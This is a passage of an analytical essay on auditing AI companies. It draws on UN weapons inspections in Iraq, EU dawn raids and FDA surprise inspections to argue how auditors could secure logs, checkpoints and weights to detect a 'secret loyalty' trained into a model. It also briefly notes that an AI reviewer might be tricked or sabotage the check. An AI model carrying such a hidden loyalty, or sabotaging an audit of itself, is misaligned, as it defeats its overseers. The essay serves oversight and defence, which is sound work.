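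Three days later Iraq kept the same team waiting for 11 hours outside an underground Republican Guard barracks at Sarabadi, southeast of Baghdad, where UNSCOM suspected there were Scud launchers. In June Iraq declared five Guard bases off limits. It had often delayed inspections before, but according to Tucker it had never rejected them outright. On 22 June Ekeus and Aziz reached an agreement that opened the bases.

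### Searching for the people who hid things

By the time of these standoffs, UNSCOM had changed its targets. Hussein Kamel's defection and the Haidar Farm documents had exposed Iraq's concealment operation, which Iraq said was over. Then in November 1995 UNSCOM learned that Iraq had been secretly trying to buy banned missile-guidance equipment abroad.

In early 1996 UNSCOM began a systematic search for what it called the "concealment mechanism", the people, vehicles and methods that Iraq used to hide things. UNSCOM reasoned that Iraq could move weapons and papers every night, but the unit that moved them had offices, drivers and records. If inspectors could identify that unit and show that it had stopped work, UNSCOM could have more confidence in Iraq's declarations.

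The main suspects, the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, were difficult to inspect because they also protected Saddam Hussein. According to an early 1997 forum report from the Washington Institute, UNSCOM agreed in June 1996 to respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns in return for access to all sites. Iraq then began to call places that UNSCOM wanted to visit "presidential areas" and closed them to foreigners.

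This also made Iraqi resistance harder to interpret. Gallucci recalled that in 1991 inspectors were encouraged when the Iraqis blocked them, because it suggested they were getting close, and they often were. But a bodyguard unit has good reason to keep foreigners out of its barracks whether or not it is hiding missiles, especially when some of the foreigners come from countries that might bomb it. In February 1998, during a crisis over access, Gallucci said the inspectors knew only where they were not allowed to go, and did not know for sure that Iraq was hiding anything.

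UNSCOM also asked for specific papers, including the minutes of the High Level Committee, the orders that assigned Guard officers to hide material, and the reports that Iraqi units must have written about the events at Abu Ghraib and Fallujah in June 1991. Iraq replied that none of them existed.

The inspections of 1996 to 1998, including the visits to 17 sites in March 1997, produced mostly circumstantial evidence. In a briefing published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, UNSCOM called the results inconclusive and acknowledged that Iraqi delays had damaged the inspections' effectiveness and credibility. It also conceded that the inspections came at "a considerable political cost". The inspections added to the evidence that Iraq had once had an organised system for hiding things, but they could not show whether that system still had anything to hide.

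### Why the raids came up empty

UNSCOM said it found less over time because Iraqi spies knew where the inspectors were going. The spying had certainly started by the first year, when the raids were still succeeding, and Iraqi intelligence improved with practice. An inspector's diary from September 1991, released by the U.S. Department of Defense (1997), mentions listening devices in the lamp on the hotel dresser and daily searches of the rooms. That year, Kay held planning talks while walking beside noisy roads and believed that the team's bus was bugged, and for a while Gallucci's people sent messages in a code based on two copies of the same novel.

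The need for helicopters made it even harder to keep inspections secret. In September 1991 Iraq refused to let UNSCOM fly its own, so the diarist's team could inspect only the area around Baghdad. Iraq later allowed the flights but required 15 hours' notice, which gave distant sites a warning.

Some of the tips were also wrong. In July 1991 the United States reported undeclared Scud missiles at a military base. A team reached Iraq within 48 hours and found decoys. Kay said that he would have found nothing without intelligence, but also that a lot of what the intelligence agencies thought they knew was wrong.

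In many raids, inspectors were looking for weapons that Iraq had already destroyed, though they could not confirm this at the time. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported that American teams had made only minor finds of actual weapons after searching occupied Iraq for well over a year.

The inspections of 2002 and 2003 help separate these explanations. UNMOVIC kept its plans secret, and Iraq, facing a threat of invasion, let the inspectors in. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that it had carried out more than 550 inspections by the end of February 2003, all without notice. It said Iraq had nearly always given access promptly, and it had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any visit beforehand. If leaks and delays had been the main reason for the empty raids of the 1990s, these inspections should have found much more.

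Hans Blix told the Security Council in June 2003 that UNMOVIC had found no evidence of continued or resumed weapons programmes, or of significant quantities of banned items, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council*. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* reports that UNMOVIC completed 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA another 237 at 148 sites. The count is less impressive than it looks, because inspectors had already visited 323 of UNMOVIC's 411 sites. But the lack of evidence fits what the Americans found after the invasion.

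The earlier raids did miss things. Iraq hid the Haidar Farm documents until August 1995, and inspectors never found them, despite having the right to enter any building in the country. In 1993 and 1994 Iraq also worked secretly on copying the gyroscopes that guide Scud missiles, using staff and factories that UNSCOM was already monitoring. UNSCOM learned of this only after Kamel's defection. The raids found no weapons because there were none, but leaks, delays and poor information are still needed to explain why they missed the documents and the gyroscope work.

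Surprise inspections could be useful even when they found nothing. UNMOVIC concluded that inspections had deterred Iraq from restarting its programmes, citing interviews with Kamel and other senior Iraqis. It gave much of the credit to regular monitoring of factories, so it is hard to know how much the surprise visits added.

### How much is a tip worth?

A simple calculation shows why the raids of 1991 did so well with so few people. Suppose a country has 1,000 possible hiding places and is using 5 of them. Inspectors visit 50 different sites, chosen at random. Assume that they always recognise a site in use when they reach it, that nothing moves between visits, and that if the country learns of a visit in advance, it clears the site and the inspectors find nothing.

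The easiest way to work out the inspectors' chance of success is to start with the chance that they miss all five. The 50 visits leave 950 sites untouched, so the first guilty site escapes with a probability of 950/1,000. If it does, the second escapes with a probability of 949/999, and so on:

950/1,000 × 949/999 × 948/998 × 947/997 × 946/996 ≈ 0.773

The inspectors therefore have a little under a 23% chance of finding at least one guilty site. If Iraqi spies learn of half the visits, only the other 25 count, and the chance falls to about 12%.

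If a defector narrows the search to 50 sites, including all 5 that hold concealed material, inspecting 10 of the 50 at random gives about a 69% chance of reaching at least one of those 5.

| Sites to choose from | Visits | Leaked | Chance of finding at least one guilty site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | none | 23% |
| 1,000 | 50 | half | 12% |
| 1,000 | 100 | none | 41% |
| 50, after a tip | 10 | none | 69% |
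| 50, after a tip | 10 | half | 42% |

Without the tip, inspectors would need more than 200 random visits to reach 69%. Even if half of the ten visits leak, the team with the tip does slightly better than a team that makes 100 secret visits at random. So good information and secrecy matter more than the number of raids, and this would also be true if the sites were a company's servers.

In some ways the assumptions overstate the inspectors' chances. A tip can be false, like the one about the Scuds, and if nothing is hidden at any of the 50 sites, the ten visits will find nothing. Leaks are also unlikely to be spread evenly. The host needs warning only of visits to sites where it has hidden something, so its spies will concentrate on those. Inspectors also sometimes fail to recognise what they are looking at, as almost happened with the crane at Tuwaitha.

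The calculations also show that a raid that finds nothing proves little. If five of 1,000 sites were hiding something, 50 random visits would miss all five 77% of the time. Visiting 411 of the 1,000 at random would be much more informative, because it would miss all five only about 7% of the time. But if there were 10,000 possible hiding places, which is plausible for a country the size of Iraq, the same 411 visits would miss all five about 81% of the time.

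## Would a surprise inspection work on a company that controls its own servers?

These calculations assume that evidence stays where it is unless someone warns the host. That was roughly true in Iraq, because clearing a building took time. The official in charge of the Baghdad building that Kay raided in September 1991 had about two weeks' warning and still could not get its nuclear papers out.

An administrator at an AI company could destroy far more in minutes, from another city. Many companies encrypt their stored data, so deleting the key makes the data unreadable without overwriting the files. A typical key is 32 bytes, so destroying a million gigabytes of training data this way takes no longer than destroying one memo.

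UNMOVIC doubted that inspections, however fast and well targeted, could stop a host from hiding or destroying even paper documents. An auditor who relies on speed alone will probably be too late to secure the evidence.

On the other hand, it is hard to delete every copy of a digital record. A message may survive on the sender's or recipient's phone, on a server or in a backup. The system may also have logged who deleted it. UN inspectors called this difficulty the "Oliver North problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Hiding Arms Data on Computers Made in America* (1997). North, an aide in the Reagan White House, shredded papers about the Iran-Contra affair, but investigators then found the information in a computer system.

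Backups are useful only if the suspects can't reach all of them. An administrator with the highest permissions may be able to delete the backups and edit the logs as well. So how quickly the auditors enter the building matters less than who controls the administrator accounts when they do.

### Raids on companies

The European Commission, which enforces competition law in the EU, regularly makes unannounced visits to companies that may want to destroy evidence. In May 2006 its inspectors visited the German energy company E.ON in Munich and left their collected documents overnight in a locked room with an adhesive seal on the door. The next morning the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears when someone peels the film off. E.ON suggested that vibrations, a cleaning fluid or the age of the film might have caused this. The Commission fined the company €38 million in 2008, and the EU's courts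 upheld the fine.

The Commission only had to show that the company had failed to keep the seal intact, and it did not prove that anyone had taken a document or even entered the room. This rule is useful for auditors because they will rarely be able to prove what a missing file contained.

Email is harder to seal than a room. In November 2009, European Commission inspectors in Prague had the Czech energy group EPH block several email accounts with new passwords that only the inspectors were supposed to know. On the second day, they found that someone had changed one password so the account's owner could get back in. On the third, they found that an employee had asked the IT department to divert emails arriving in some of the blocked accounts. The Commission fined EPH €2.5 million. The inspectors had arrived without warning and knew which accounts they wanted, but they still had to rely on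 the company's own IT staff to keep those accounts blocked.

A single employee can also destroy evidence. In March 2023, the Commission raided International Flavors & Fragrances, an American maker of scents. During the raid, a senior employee who knew about the inspection deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The company admitted this and cooperated, so the Commission halved the fine, to €15.9 million.

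The ride-hailing company Uber prepared for raids. Bloomberg reported in January 2018 that it had a system called Ripley that let staff in San Francisco lock computers in its foreign offices. When Quebec's tax authority raided the Montreal office with a warrant in May 2015, local managers alerted headquarters, which logged off every computer there. The investigators left without the records they sought. Bloomberg's sources said Uber used Ripley at least two dozen times. Uber replied that it had security procedures to protect its data, as other companies do, and that its policy was to cooperate with valid searches. A Quebec judge wrote in 2016 that the company's conduct in Montreal had the characteristics of an attempt to obstruct justice.

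Uber's office contained screens and keyboards, but the records were on servers elsewhere, and the people who controlled access to them were thousands of kilometres away. Uber therefore did not need to delete anything. An auditor who makes a surprise visit to an AI company's headquarters could face the same problem. For the surprise to be useful, the auditor would have to reach the company's administrators at the same moment, wherever they are.

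These cases may also make obstruction look easier to catch than it is, because a deletion that nobody noticed would not have become public or led to a fine.

### Do unannounced visits find more?

Surprise seems likely to help inspectors, but there is little good evidence on how much. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017), one of the few randomised trials, found that unannounced quality inspections of Danish public hospitals were no better than announced ones at detecting problems. The hospitals were not suspected of hiding anything, though, and many of their problems may have been too big to fix before an announced visit.

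Drug factories are a closer comparison, because some of them have falsified records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects foreign factories that make drugs for Americans, usually with long notice. In 2014 and 2015, it tried inspecting factories in India with little or no notice and found widespread misconduct, but then ended the experiment.

In March 2022 the FDA began a more careful pilot in India, later extending it to China. According to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the FDA plans about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections across the two countries. It will compare what the investigators observe and how much time and money each visit takes. Congress asked for differences in the number and type of violations, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World.

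By May 2024 the FDA had begun 114 of these inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. It expected the final evaluation to take several more years. In January 2025 it was still evaluating interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits anyway.

Even the finished pilot may be too small to show whether surprise inspections find more serious problems. In 2019, before the pandemic, 13% of all FDA drug inspections ended in the most serious classification, which means the agency should take regulatory action. If announced visits in the pilot have the same rate and each group has 250 visits, luck alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by about 3 percentage points. The FDA would probably notice if surprise raised the true rate to 21%, but it could easily miss a rise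 to 16%. With only the 94 unannounced and 20 announced visits begun in India by May 2024, luck would typically shift the difference by about 8 points.

The FDA also sends two investigators on each unannounced visit, for safety, whereas most of its inspections used to have one. If the unannounced visits find more, the second investigator may be part of the reason.

A surprise inspection finds little if the inspectors don't look hard, so who they are may matter even more than how many there are. Members of Congress reviewed earlier FDA inspections in India and described the results in a letter quoted by Udayavani, an Indian newspaper. Two inspectors found no problems in any of their 24 inspections, while 16 others found problems in every one of more than 325. Even if half of all factories were spotless, the chance of 24 clean results in a row would be about one in 17 million. It's more likely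 that the two inspectors missed problems than that they visited unusually good factories.

Surprise inspections also have some practical drawbacks. On two of the early visits in India, the FDA's investigators found another country's regulators already at the factory. On a third, they found that the company had gone out of business. These are small problems for an agency that makes hundreds of inspections, but an auditor of an AI company may get only one chance.

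The FDA's definitions limit the comparison most. An unannounced visit can come with up to 72 hours' notice, while an announced one comes with at least eight weeks'. Seventy-two hours is too short to rebuild a contaminated production line but long enough to delete a great many files. If the pilot finds that surprise works, the result will be good evidence about factories but much weaker evidence about servers.

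### What to secure first

An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would want to know which training run produced it, who ordered that run and what data went in. The company has probably recorded much of this for its own use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) makes this point about researchers who might break an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Research is difficult, so researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, and this often leaves a paper trail for someone with a search warrant.

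The auditor can't copy everything at once. A sensible copying order depends on how quickly each record might disappear and whether anything else could replace it.

| Order | What to secure | What it could reveal | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Administrator accounts, encryption keys and automatic deletion settings | Who is able to change or erase the rest | Whoever holds these can destroy everything below |
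| 2 | Access logs and staff messages | Who did what, and who asked for it | Many systems delete them after days or weeks |
| 3 | Run logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | When the model's behaviour changed, and during which job | Companies clear out old checkpoints to save space |
| 4 | Weights of the model in use | The loyalty itself, if tests can find it | The company needs the model, but could swap in a clean version |
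| 5 | Post-training data and code history | The examples or instructions that taught the loyalty | Engineers often have their own copies of the code |
| 6 | The much larger data from earlier training | Anything planted before post-training | Copying it may take many days |

Some of these records are small enough to take away quickly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about 27 minutes. Copying a petabyte of training data, 500 times as much, takes more than nine days at the same speed.

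For the larger collections, the auditor can start with a fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's entire contents. Even a slight change to the file produces a different fingerprint, so the auditor can leave the data with the company and check later whether it has changed. But a fingerprint does not stop anyone from deleting the data. The auditor would also have to run the program independently, because a company that controls the software could supply the fingerprint of a different file.

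Checkpoints are worth an auditor's attention because they can help show when a model changed. If the model in use favours the chief executive and a checkpoint from March doesn't, the auditor can concentrate on what happened after March. Without checkpoints, the auditor may have to go through years of training.

The auditor should also copy records from departments that had nothing to do with training. According to a former IAEA inspector, in an account published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023), some of the best information on Iraq's nuclear programme came from its safety department, which knew where all the sites were because it had to provide firefighting for them. At an AI company, the people who allocate computing time, pay the bills and manage building access may have an equally complete picture, and anyone hiding evidence might overlook their records.

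### How the UN searched Iraq's computers

By 1997 UNSCOM's teams included computer specialists. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Iraq was moving weapons data from bulky paper files to disks, which were easy to scatter. The specialists searched hard drives and recovered files that someone had erased after copying them to disks.

The inspectors were searching for data that might be anywhere. A dispute that autumn had just kept them out of the country for three weeks, and the newspaper's sources suspected that Iraq had used the time to disperse more disks. Some officials also feared that Iraq was designing nuclear warheads on its computers. The Iraq Survey Group later found no nuclear weapons programme in the period before the invasion, so recovering more of the disks would probably not have revealed one.

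UNMOVIC's computer searches produced some useful information, especially on what Iraq had bought for its missile programme. Specialists copied data at a site and searched it for key words and phrases at the inspectors' Baghdad headquarters. UNMOVIC found that this work depended heavily on good key words and on translators, and that the need for both slowed it down.

A keyword search finds only the words the searcher thinks of. Iraq gave its secret projects numbers, such as Project 1728 for missile engines, so an inspector who had never heard of Project 1728 could search for "missile engine" and miss its files. Inspectors also needed translators to read the results, but there were never enough, and few knew the technical vocabulary or the local Iraqi expressions. When a second translator checked a translation, its meaning often changed, sometimes a lot.

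The nuclear inspectors solved part of this problem by hiring people with two skills. One inspector recalled in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, that the headquarters team always included one or two Arabic speakers, who were usually also computer specialists. When they had nothing urgent to translate, they built tools for organising the team's information.

The most instructive computer search took place in the last weeks before the 2003 invasion. The IAEA wanted the records of trading companies in Baghdad that had imported goods for the military. American officials had said that some of these goods, including aluminium tubes, were for enriching uranium. The IAEA's team, which included forensic specialists from France and the American national laboratories, brought its own copying machines, toner and generators in case Iraq interfered. The visits surprised the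 Iraqis, who were used to inspections of factories and test sites.

The French specialists advised against searching the computers in the offices, because an employee often has to help the investigator find the files and can see what the investigator searches for. The team instead copied every bit on each hard drive and took the copies away to study. This avoided the mistake earlier inspectors made by laying out their evidence in front of Iraqi officials.

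The inspectors made two copies of each drive and calculated a fingerprint. The IAEA kept one copy and gave the other to Iraq's government in a container with an IAEA seal. If Iraq later suspected that someone had planted evidence, the two sides could compare the copies. An AI company would probably insist on something similar, and auditors should be glad to agree, since it also protects them from being falsely accused of planting evidence.

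The records cleared Iraq of the accusations about these purchases. The tubes were for rockets, and some magnets that had aroused suspicion were for loudspeakers. The team found no nuclear-related transactions before the threat of war forced it to leave.

SIPRI's account calls the searches extremely successful, but Iraq wanted them to succeed. Its officials objected briefly to the copying, then agreed because they knew the records would help them. An executive hiding something would have a strong reason to withhold the keys to an encrypted drive, and inspectors couldn't read their copy without those keys.

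Auditors also need to protect the evidence after they collect it. FBI agents found the sealed drives in Baghdad after the invasion, and the IAEA asked for them back but never got them. UNMOVIC admitted that inspectors had lost or misplaced some of their own documents, and that others had been stolen. UNMOVIC (2005) described a secure electronic archive with detailed search tools, but by then its inspectors had been out of Iraq for two years. Losing a copy of a leading model's weights could do far more harm than losing a memo, because the copy might reach a criminal or a foreign government. The company could therefore fairly argue for keeping it in a guarded room that neither side can enter alone.

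AI should make reading the evidence much quicker than it was in Iraq. A model can search a whole archive in any language for suspicious conduct rather than particular words, which would help a great deal because executives are unlikely to write "secret loyalty" in their messages. Scher discusses similar automated reviews of a company's code and warns that the reviewing model must be hard to trick and must not sabotage the check. Auditors should therefore not use the suspect company's own model, which might have the loyalty they are looking for.

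### Preservation orders and missing records

Since auditors can't copy everything on the first day, they need the company to keep the rest. A preservation order legally requires this, though it doesn't physically prevent deletion. A court can sometimes issue one without telling the company beforehand, so that the order and the auditors arrive together. If the order arrives a week earlier, a guilty executive can use it to work out what to delete before the auditors come.

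The order should cover automatic deletion as well as deliberate deletion. A company may have set its chat system to erase messages after a few weeks, and evidence will keep disappearing unless someone changes the setting.

A court has already imposed such a duty on OpenAI. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices. Its duty to keep new logs ended that September. The order covered users' conversations rather than training records, and the court relied on OpenAI to carry it out. Relying on the company is reasonable if it might be careless, but much weaker if the suspect is the person who gives the administrators their instructions.

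Fines may not change this. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstructing an inspection. A chief executive who had planted a secret loyalty in a product used by governments might accept that fine to hide the evidence, especially since shareholders would pay most of it. Personal penalties are a better deterrent. In the United States, a person who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison, which might make an administrator hesitate to carry out the chief executive's request.

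Courts can also draw conclusions from missing records. Under the US rules for federal civil cases, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. The judge must first find that the party had a duty to keep the records, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and intended to deprive the other side of them.

The requirement of intent matters because companies often lose files by accident. Iraq also shows the risk of reading too much into missing records, since most of the weapons were gone too. Missing logs would justify a closer look at an AI company, and perhaps a penalty for whoever deleted them, but they would not show that the model has a secret loyalty.

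### Watching all the time

The UN also tried to avoid the race to a site by having monitoring already in place. In August 1994 UNSCOM began full monitoring of Iraq's missile factories. By October 1995, according to the United Nations, it had put tamper-proof tags and labels on more than 120 pieces of equipment and installed over 40 video cameras at 16 sites. Inspectors in Baghdad could watch the footage remotely, and they collected the tapes at least every 30 days. They also routinely visited more than 30 sites without notice.

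In April 1995 UNSCOM told Iraq to destroy five important pieces of equipment bought for building banned missile engines, and to stop using them in the meantime. Factory staff kept using them to make parts for Iraq's current missile programmes, which UNSCOM discovered mainly from the cameras. Iraq tried to delay, but destroyed the equipment by the end of July after UNSCOM reported the matter to the Security Council. That summer inspectors also caught Iraq moving and using four major items of tagged chemical equipment at two sites without permission.

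The cameras recorded the machines while they were running, so inspectors did not have to arrive before someone switched them off. UNMOVIC credited the monitoring with halting missile projects that Iraq had tried to conceal in 1992 and 1993, and said that Iraq resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country.

Sunlight blinded some of the cameras at certain times of day, dust covered the lenses, and power cuts left rooms dark at night. Reviewing the tapes took a lot of work. Iraq also often avoided using a machine when a camera was pointing at it. This may have been a success if the machine had no substitute, but if Iraq had another one elsewhere, it could have moved the work there.

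At an AI company, the equivalent of a camera would be a log that automatically copies each new entry to storage the company doesn't control. The log would record each training run, the data and code used, the person who started it, and the resulting weights. The company could add entries to this storage but could not change or delete old ones. If an executive later destroyed the company's own record of a run, the auditor would still have the copy made at the time.

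Tampering is easier to detect if each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 501, so the forger has to alter 501 as well, then 502, and so on to the end. An auditor who has kept the latest fingerprint can see that the new chain ends differently. Scher suggests that companies under an international agreement keep a related record, a cryptographically signed ledger of their software code that inspectors could audit later.

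Like the cameras, the log covers only the places where it is installed, so an executive could train the loyalty on computers that aren't connected to it. The auditor could compare the logged work with the total capacity of the company's chips, but this would catch only large gaps. Suppose the company has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A week-long run on eight chips would use 1,344 chip-hours, or about 0.02% of the total. Ordinary crashes and idle time would easily hide that. Eight chips may be enough for serious work. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two well-known models with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

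Inspectors could more easily check the weights when the company puts them into use, much as UNSCOM checked its tags. The fingerprint of every model in use should match that of the weights at the end of a logged training run. If an executive secretly trains a loyalty into a model and swaps in the altered weights, their fingerprint won't match anything in the log. But proving which weights the company's chips are running is difficult. Scher notes that chips can't yet easily provide this proof to outsiders, partly because the hardware and software are proprietary.

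A few thousand training examples among millions could also introduce a loyalty during a properly logged run. The log would contain those examples, but nothing in it would mark them as suspicious. UNSCOM's cameras similarly filmed ordinary-looking factory machines, and the film was incriminating only because the inspectors already knew where the machines had come from and had ordered Iraq to stop using them.

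Someone therefore has to examine the records, and sampling would make this manageable. Three times a year, UNSCOM chose 10% of Iraq's permitted missiles and required Iraq to present them for inspection. If it chose at random each time, any given missile had about a 27% chance of being inspected at least once a year. An auditor could choose training runs the same way and study their data closely. One bad run would probably escape the first year's checks, but the company could not know that in advance, and the auditor could still examine the log if suspicion arose later.

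The auditor could also station people inside the company. Scher points out that the United States has kept full-time resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Resident auditors would learn how the company normally works, which an outsider arriving for a raid would not know, and they might notice if a team suddenly began using different servers.

Monitoring has to start before the misconduct does. UNSCOM's full missile monitoring began more than three years after the ceasefire, too late to record Iraq's earlier programmes. If an AI company switches on a log after an accusation, the log will record the next training run, but a secret loyalty may already be in the model. The company would have to accept the log before anyone suspected it of misconduct, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

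## What did Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995 reveal?

Much of what the inspectors learned about Iraq's old weapons programmes came out after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run them, defected to Jordan. Iraq itself disclosed several of its biggest secrets in the two weeks before UN inspectors interviewed Kamel, although people often credit him with revealing them.

### From the first admission to the farm

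Iraq's first big admission that summer came before Kamel left. In late May Tariq Aziz told Rolf Ekeus that Iraq would discuss biological weapons if UNSCOM and the IAEA declared the chemical, missile and nuclear files closed. Ekeus reported in June that most of the chemical and missile work was done. UNSCOM's briefing, published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calls this an implicit deal. UNSCOM had also found imports of bacterial growth medium that Iraq could not explain. On 1 July Iraqi officials admitted that Iraq had run an offensive biological programme and made two agents in large quantities, but they denied putting any agent into weapons.

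Iraq's position then hardened. On 17 July Saddam Hussein threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions, and a few days later the foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August. On 4 August Iraq gave Ekeus a written biological declaration that still denied filling any weapons, although UNSCOM's experts had seen a draft in July and strongly advised Iraq not to submit it.

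Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August, and the United Nations report of October 1995 describes what followed. On 10 August Ekeus was still passing Iraq's ultimatum on to the Security Council. On 13 August he received a letter from General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, inviting him back to Baghdad because the government had discovered that Kamel had been hiding important information. The next day Aziz withdrew the deadline.

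On 17 August Iraqi officials told Ekeus to disregard the declaration they had given him 13 days earlier. They now said Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with botulinum toxin, anthrax or aflatoxin, and had deployed them at four places in January 1991. Over the next two days they admitted that Iraq had made its own engines for Scud-type missiles.

On 20 August Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had handed over no documents to support any of this. Shortly afterwards, as his team prepared to leave for the airfield, Amer suggested they stop at a farm on the way.

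The UN did not interview Kamel until 22 August. American and British intelligence officers also questioned him, and according to The Independent's *Saddam's prodigals risk road back to Baghdad*, he told everything he knew in his first days in Jordan. Baghdad could not know exactly what he had said, and Gilligan's *Iraq's most senior defector*, a 2003 BBC report, describes panic-stricken officials trying to anticipate it. A secret Iraqi intelligence committee was still guessing when it met on 28 August. It thought it "apparent" that Kamel had told the Americans about a document on invading Kuwait and Saudi Arabia again, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service* (1995).

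Much of what the inspectors gained in August therefore came from the regime's fear of what Kamel might say, but they also deserve some credit. In the Arms Control Association's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*, Ekeus counts the discovery of the biological, missile-engine and VX programmes among the major successes of UNSCOM's own scientists. That is fair for the biological programme, which they had pushed Iraq into admitting by 1 July, but less convincing for VX, because UNSCOM learned the real size of that programme from the papers at the farm.

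### What was in the boxes

In a locked chicken house at the farm, the inspectors found metal and wooden boxes packed with papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and photographs. UNSCOM later counted 150 boxes. The papers came to well over half a million pages, most about the nuclear programme. The inspectors also found some banned missile parts and, outside, shipping containers full of assorted equipment.

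Most of the chemical, biological and missile documents came from the sites where the work was done. Nothing came from the headquarters of the agency that ran the weapons factories, or from the archives of the Ministry of Defence, though senior officials had recently said that the ministry's records were intact and detailed. Those files were the most likely to show who gave the orders. UNSCOM also believed Iraq was withholding production records and documents about its foreign suppliers.

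The biological papers seemed to be a small part of what the programme must have produced. Barton Gellman, who covered UNSCOM for The Washington Post, said in Frontline's *a defector's revelations* that they described only research and contained nothing about putting agents into weapons. Three days before it handed over the boxes, Iraq had admitted filling bombs and warheads with these agents, so the inspectors learned more about the weapons from its officials than from the papers.

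Even so, the papers and the admissions changed the accounts of all four programmes.

| Programme | Iraq's account before Kamel left | The account by October 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| VX nerve agent | Laboratory work from April 1987 to September 1988, then abandoned | Work from at least May 1985 to December 1990, with production on an industrial scale |
| Biological weapons | Agents made but never put into weapons | 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled |
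| Missiles | 89 destroyed in secret, no home-made engines | 83 destroyed in secret, engines built from imported and local parts |
| Nuclear weapons | No mention of a crash programme | An order after August 1990 to make a bomb quickly from reactor fuel |

One of the VX papers, from 1989, proposed a strategic store of a compound one step away from VX, which Iraq could convert at any time. In September 1995 Iraq admitted making 65 tonnes of choline, an ingredient used only for VX and enough for about 90 tonnes of it. Iraq had also held enough of two other ingredients for more than 400 tonnes. These quantities are not evidence that Iraq made that much VX, but it could not prove that it had disposed of the ingredients, so UNSCOM could not rule out a hidden stock.

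The nuclear crash programme mattered because it offered Iraq a faster way to get weapons material. Iraq's enrichment plants were years from producing enough uranium for a bomb, but the country already had highly enriched uranium in the IAEA-supervised civilian fuel for its French and Russian research reactors.

The revelations about missiles undermined UNSCOM's material balance, its attempt to account for each of the 819 Scuds Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. Iraq had added six imaginary missiles to the number it said it had destroyed. UNSCOM concluded that this was meant to hide undeclared tests and Iraq's efforts to build its own missiles. A missile used in a secret test would have been unaccounted for unless Iraq listed it as destroyed.

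The chemical ledger was wrong too, because Iraq had previously declared the biological bombs and warheads as chemical ones. In June, UNSCOM had thought both ledgers were nearly finished, partly because Iraq had picked numbers that would add up. An AI company could similarly falsify its computing records by listing the hours spent on a secret training run as crashed jobs.

### Three hours in Amman

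Ekeus stopped in Jordan on his way home and met Kamel on the evening of 22 August. Ekeus brought Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich, an UNSCOM official who took notes. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records their conversation of about three hours in 15 pages.

Kamel told the UN inspectors, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. But Iraq had kept the blueprints and moulds for making missiles, and the Special Guards were hiding two Scud launchers, one of them in pieces. When Smidovich, one of the inspectors, asked why anyone would keep launchers without missiles, Kamel said it was the first step back to production.

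Kamel also warned that employees of the weapons agency had been told to take documents home, and he predicted "a new war of searches". The Iraqi government said the hidden papers had been at a single farm. If Kamel was right, others were scattered among private houses, and inspectors would have had little idea which houses to search.

Partway through the interview, Kamel sent for a Major Ezzeddin, who said that two missile moulds had been hidden on his farm until 1992. He was apparently the same Major Izzadin whose villa UNSCOM later investigated.

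Kamel was often wrong about details. He said Iraq had stopped making VX after its war with Iran, which ended in 1988, and that he did not remember production starting again. The farm papers showed the programme had continued until December 1990. He said there had been no flight tests of chemical warheads, then conceded there might have been one. Iraq admitted to three the following month. He also flatly denied the nuclear crash programme, which Iraq had just acknowledged. Iraq had little reason to invent such a damaging story, so its admission is more believable than his denial.

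The questioners sometimes gave Kamel the answers. He said that Iraq had filled "very few" missile warheads with biological agents. Ekeus suggested 25, and Kamel agreed. Iraq had given Ekeus that number five days earlier, so Kamel's agreement added almost no evidence. If Ekeus had let Kamel give a number first, a match would have corroborated Iraq's figure.

Kamel's main claim, that the weapons had been destroyed, was better supported. Barry reported in *The Defector's Secrets*, a 2003 Newsweek story, that Kamel told American and British intelligence the same thing, and that a military aide who had defected with him backed him up. The two men could have agreed on a story beforehand, but no stockpiles turned up after the invasion, so Kamel was right on the most important question.

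Ekeus did not believe Kamel. He later told the BBC that Iraq had never proved it had destroyed many of its biological weapons and some of its chemical ones, and that growth medium was still missing. His objection was reasonable in 1995, because Kamel had brought no proof and Iraq had just replaced a declaration that it had called complete less than two weeks earlier.

### Was the interpreter a spy?

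UNSCOM's note casts doubt on the *Der Spiegel* story that the UN's interpreter was one of Kamel's agents. According to the note, the interpreter that evening came from the court of the King of Jordan. The note doesn't mention Kamel refusing to talk.

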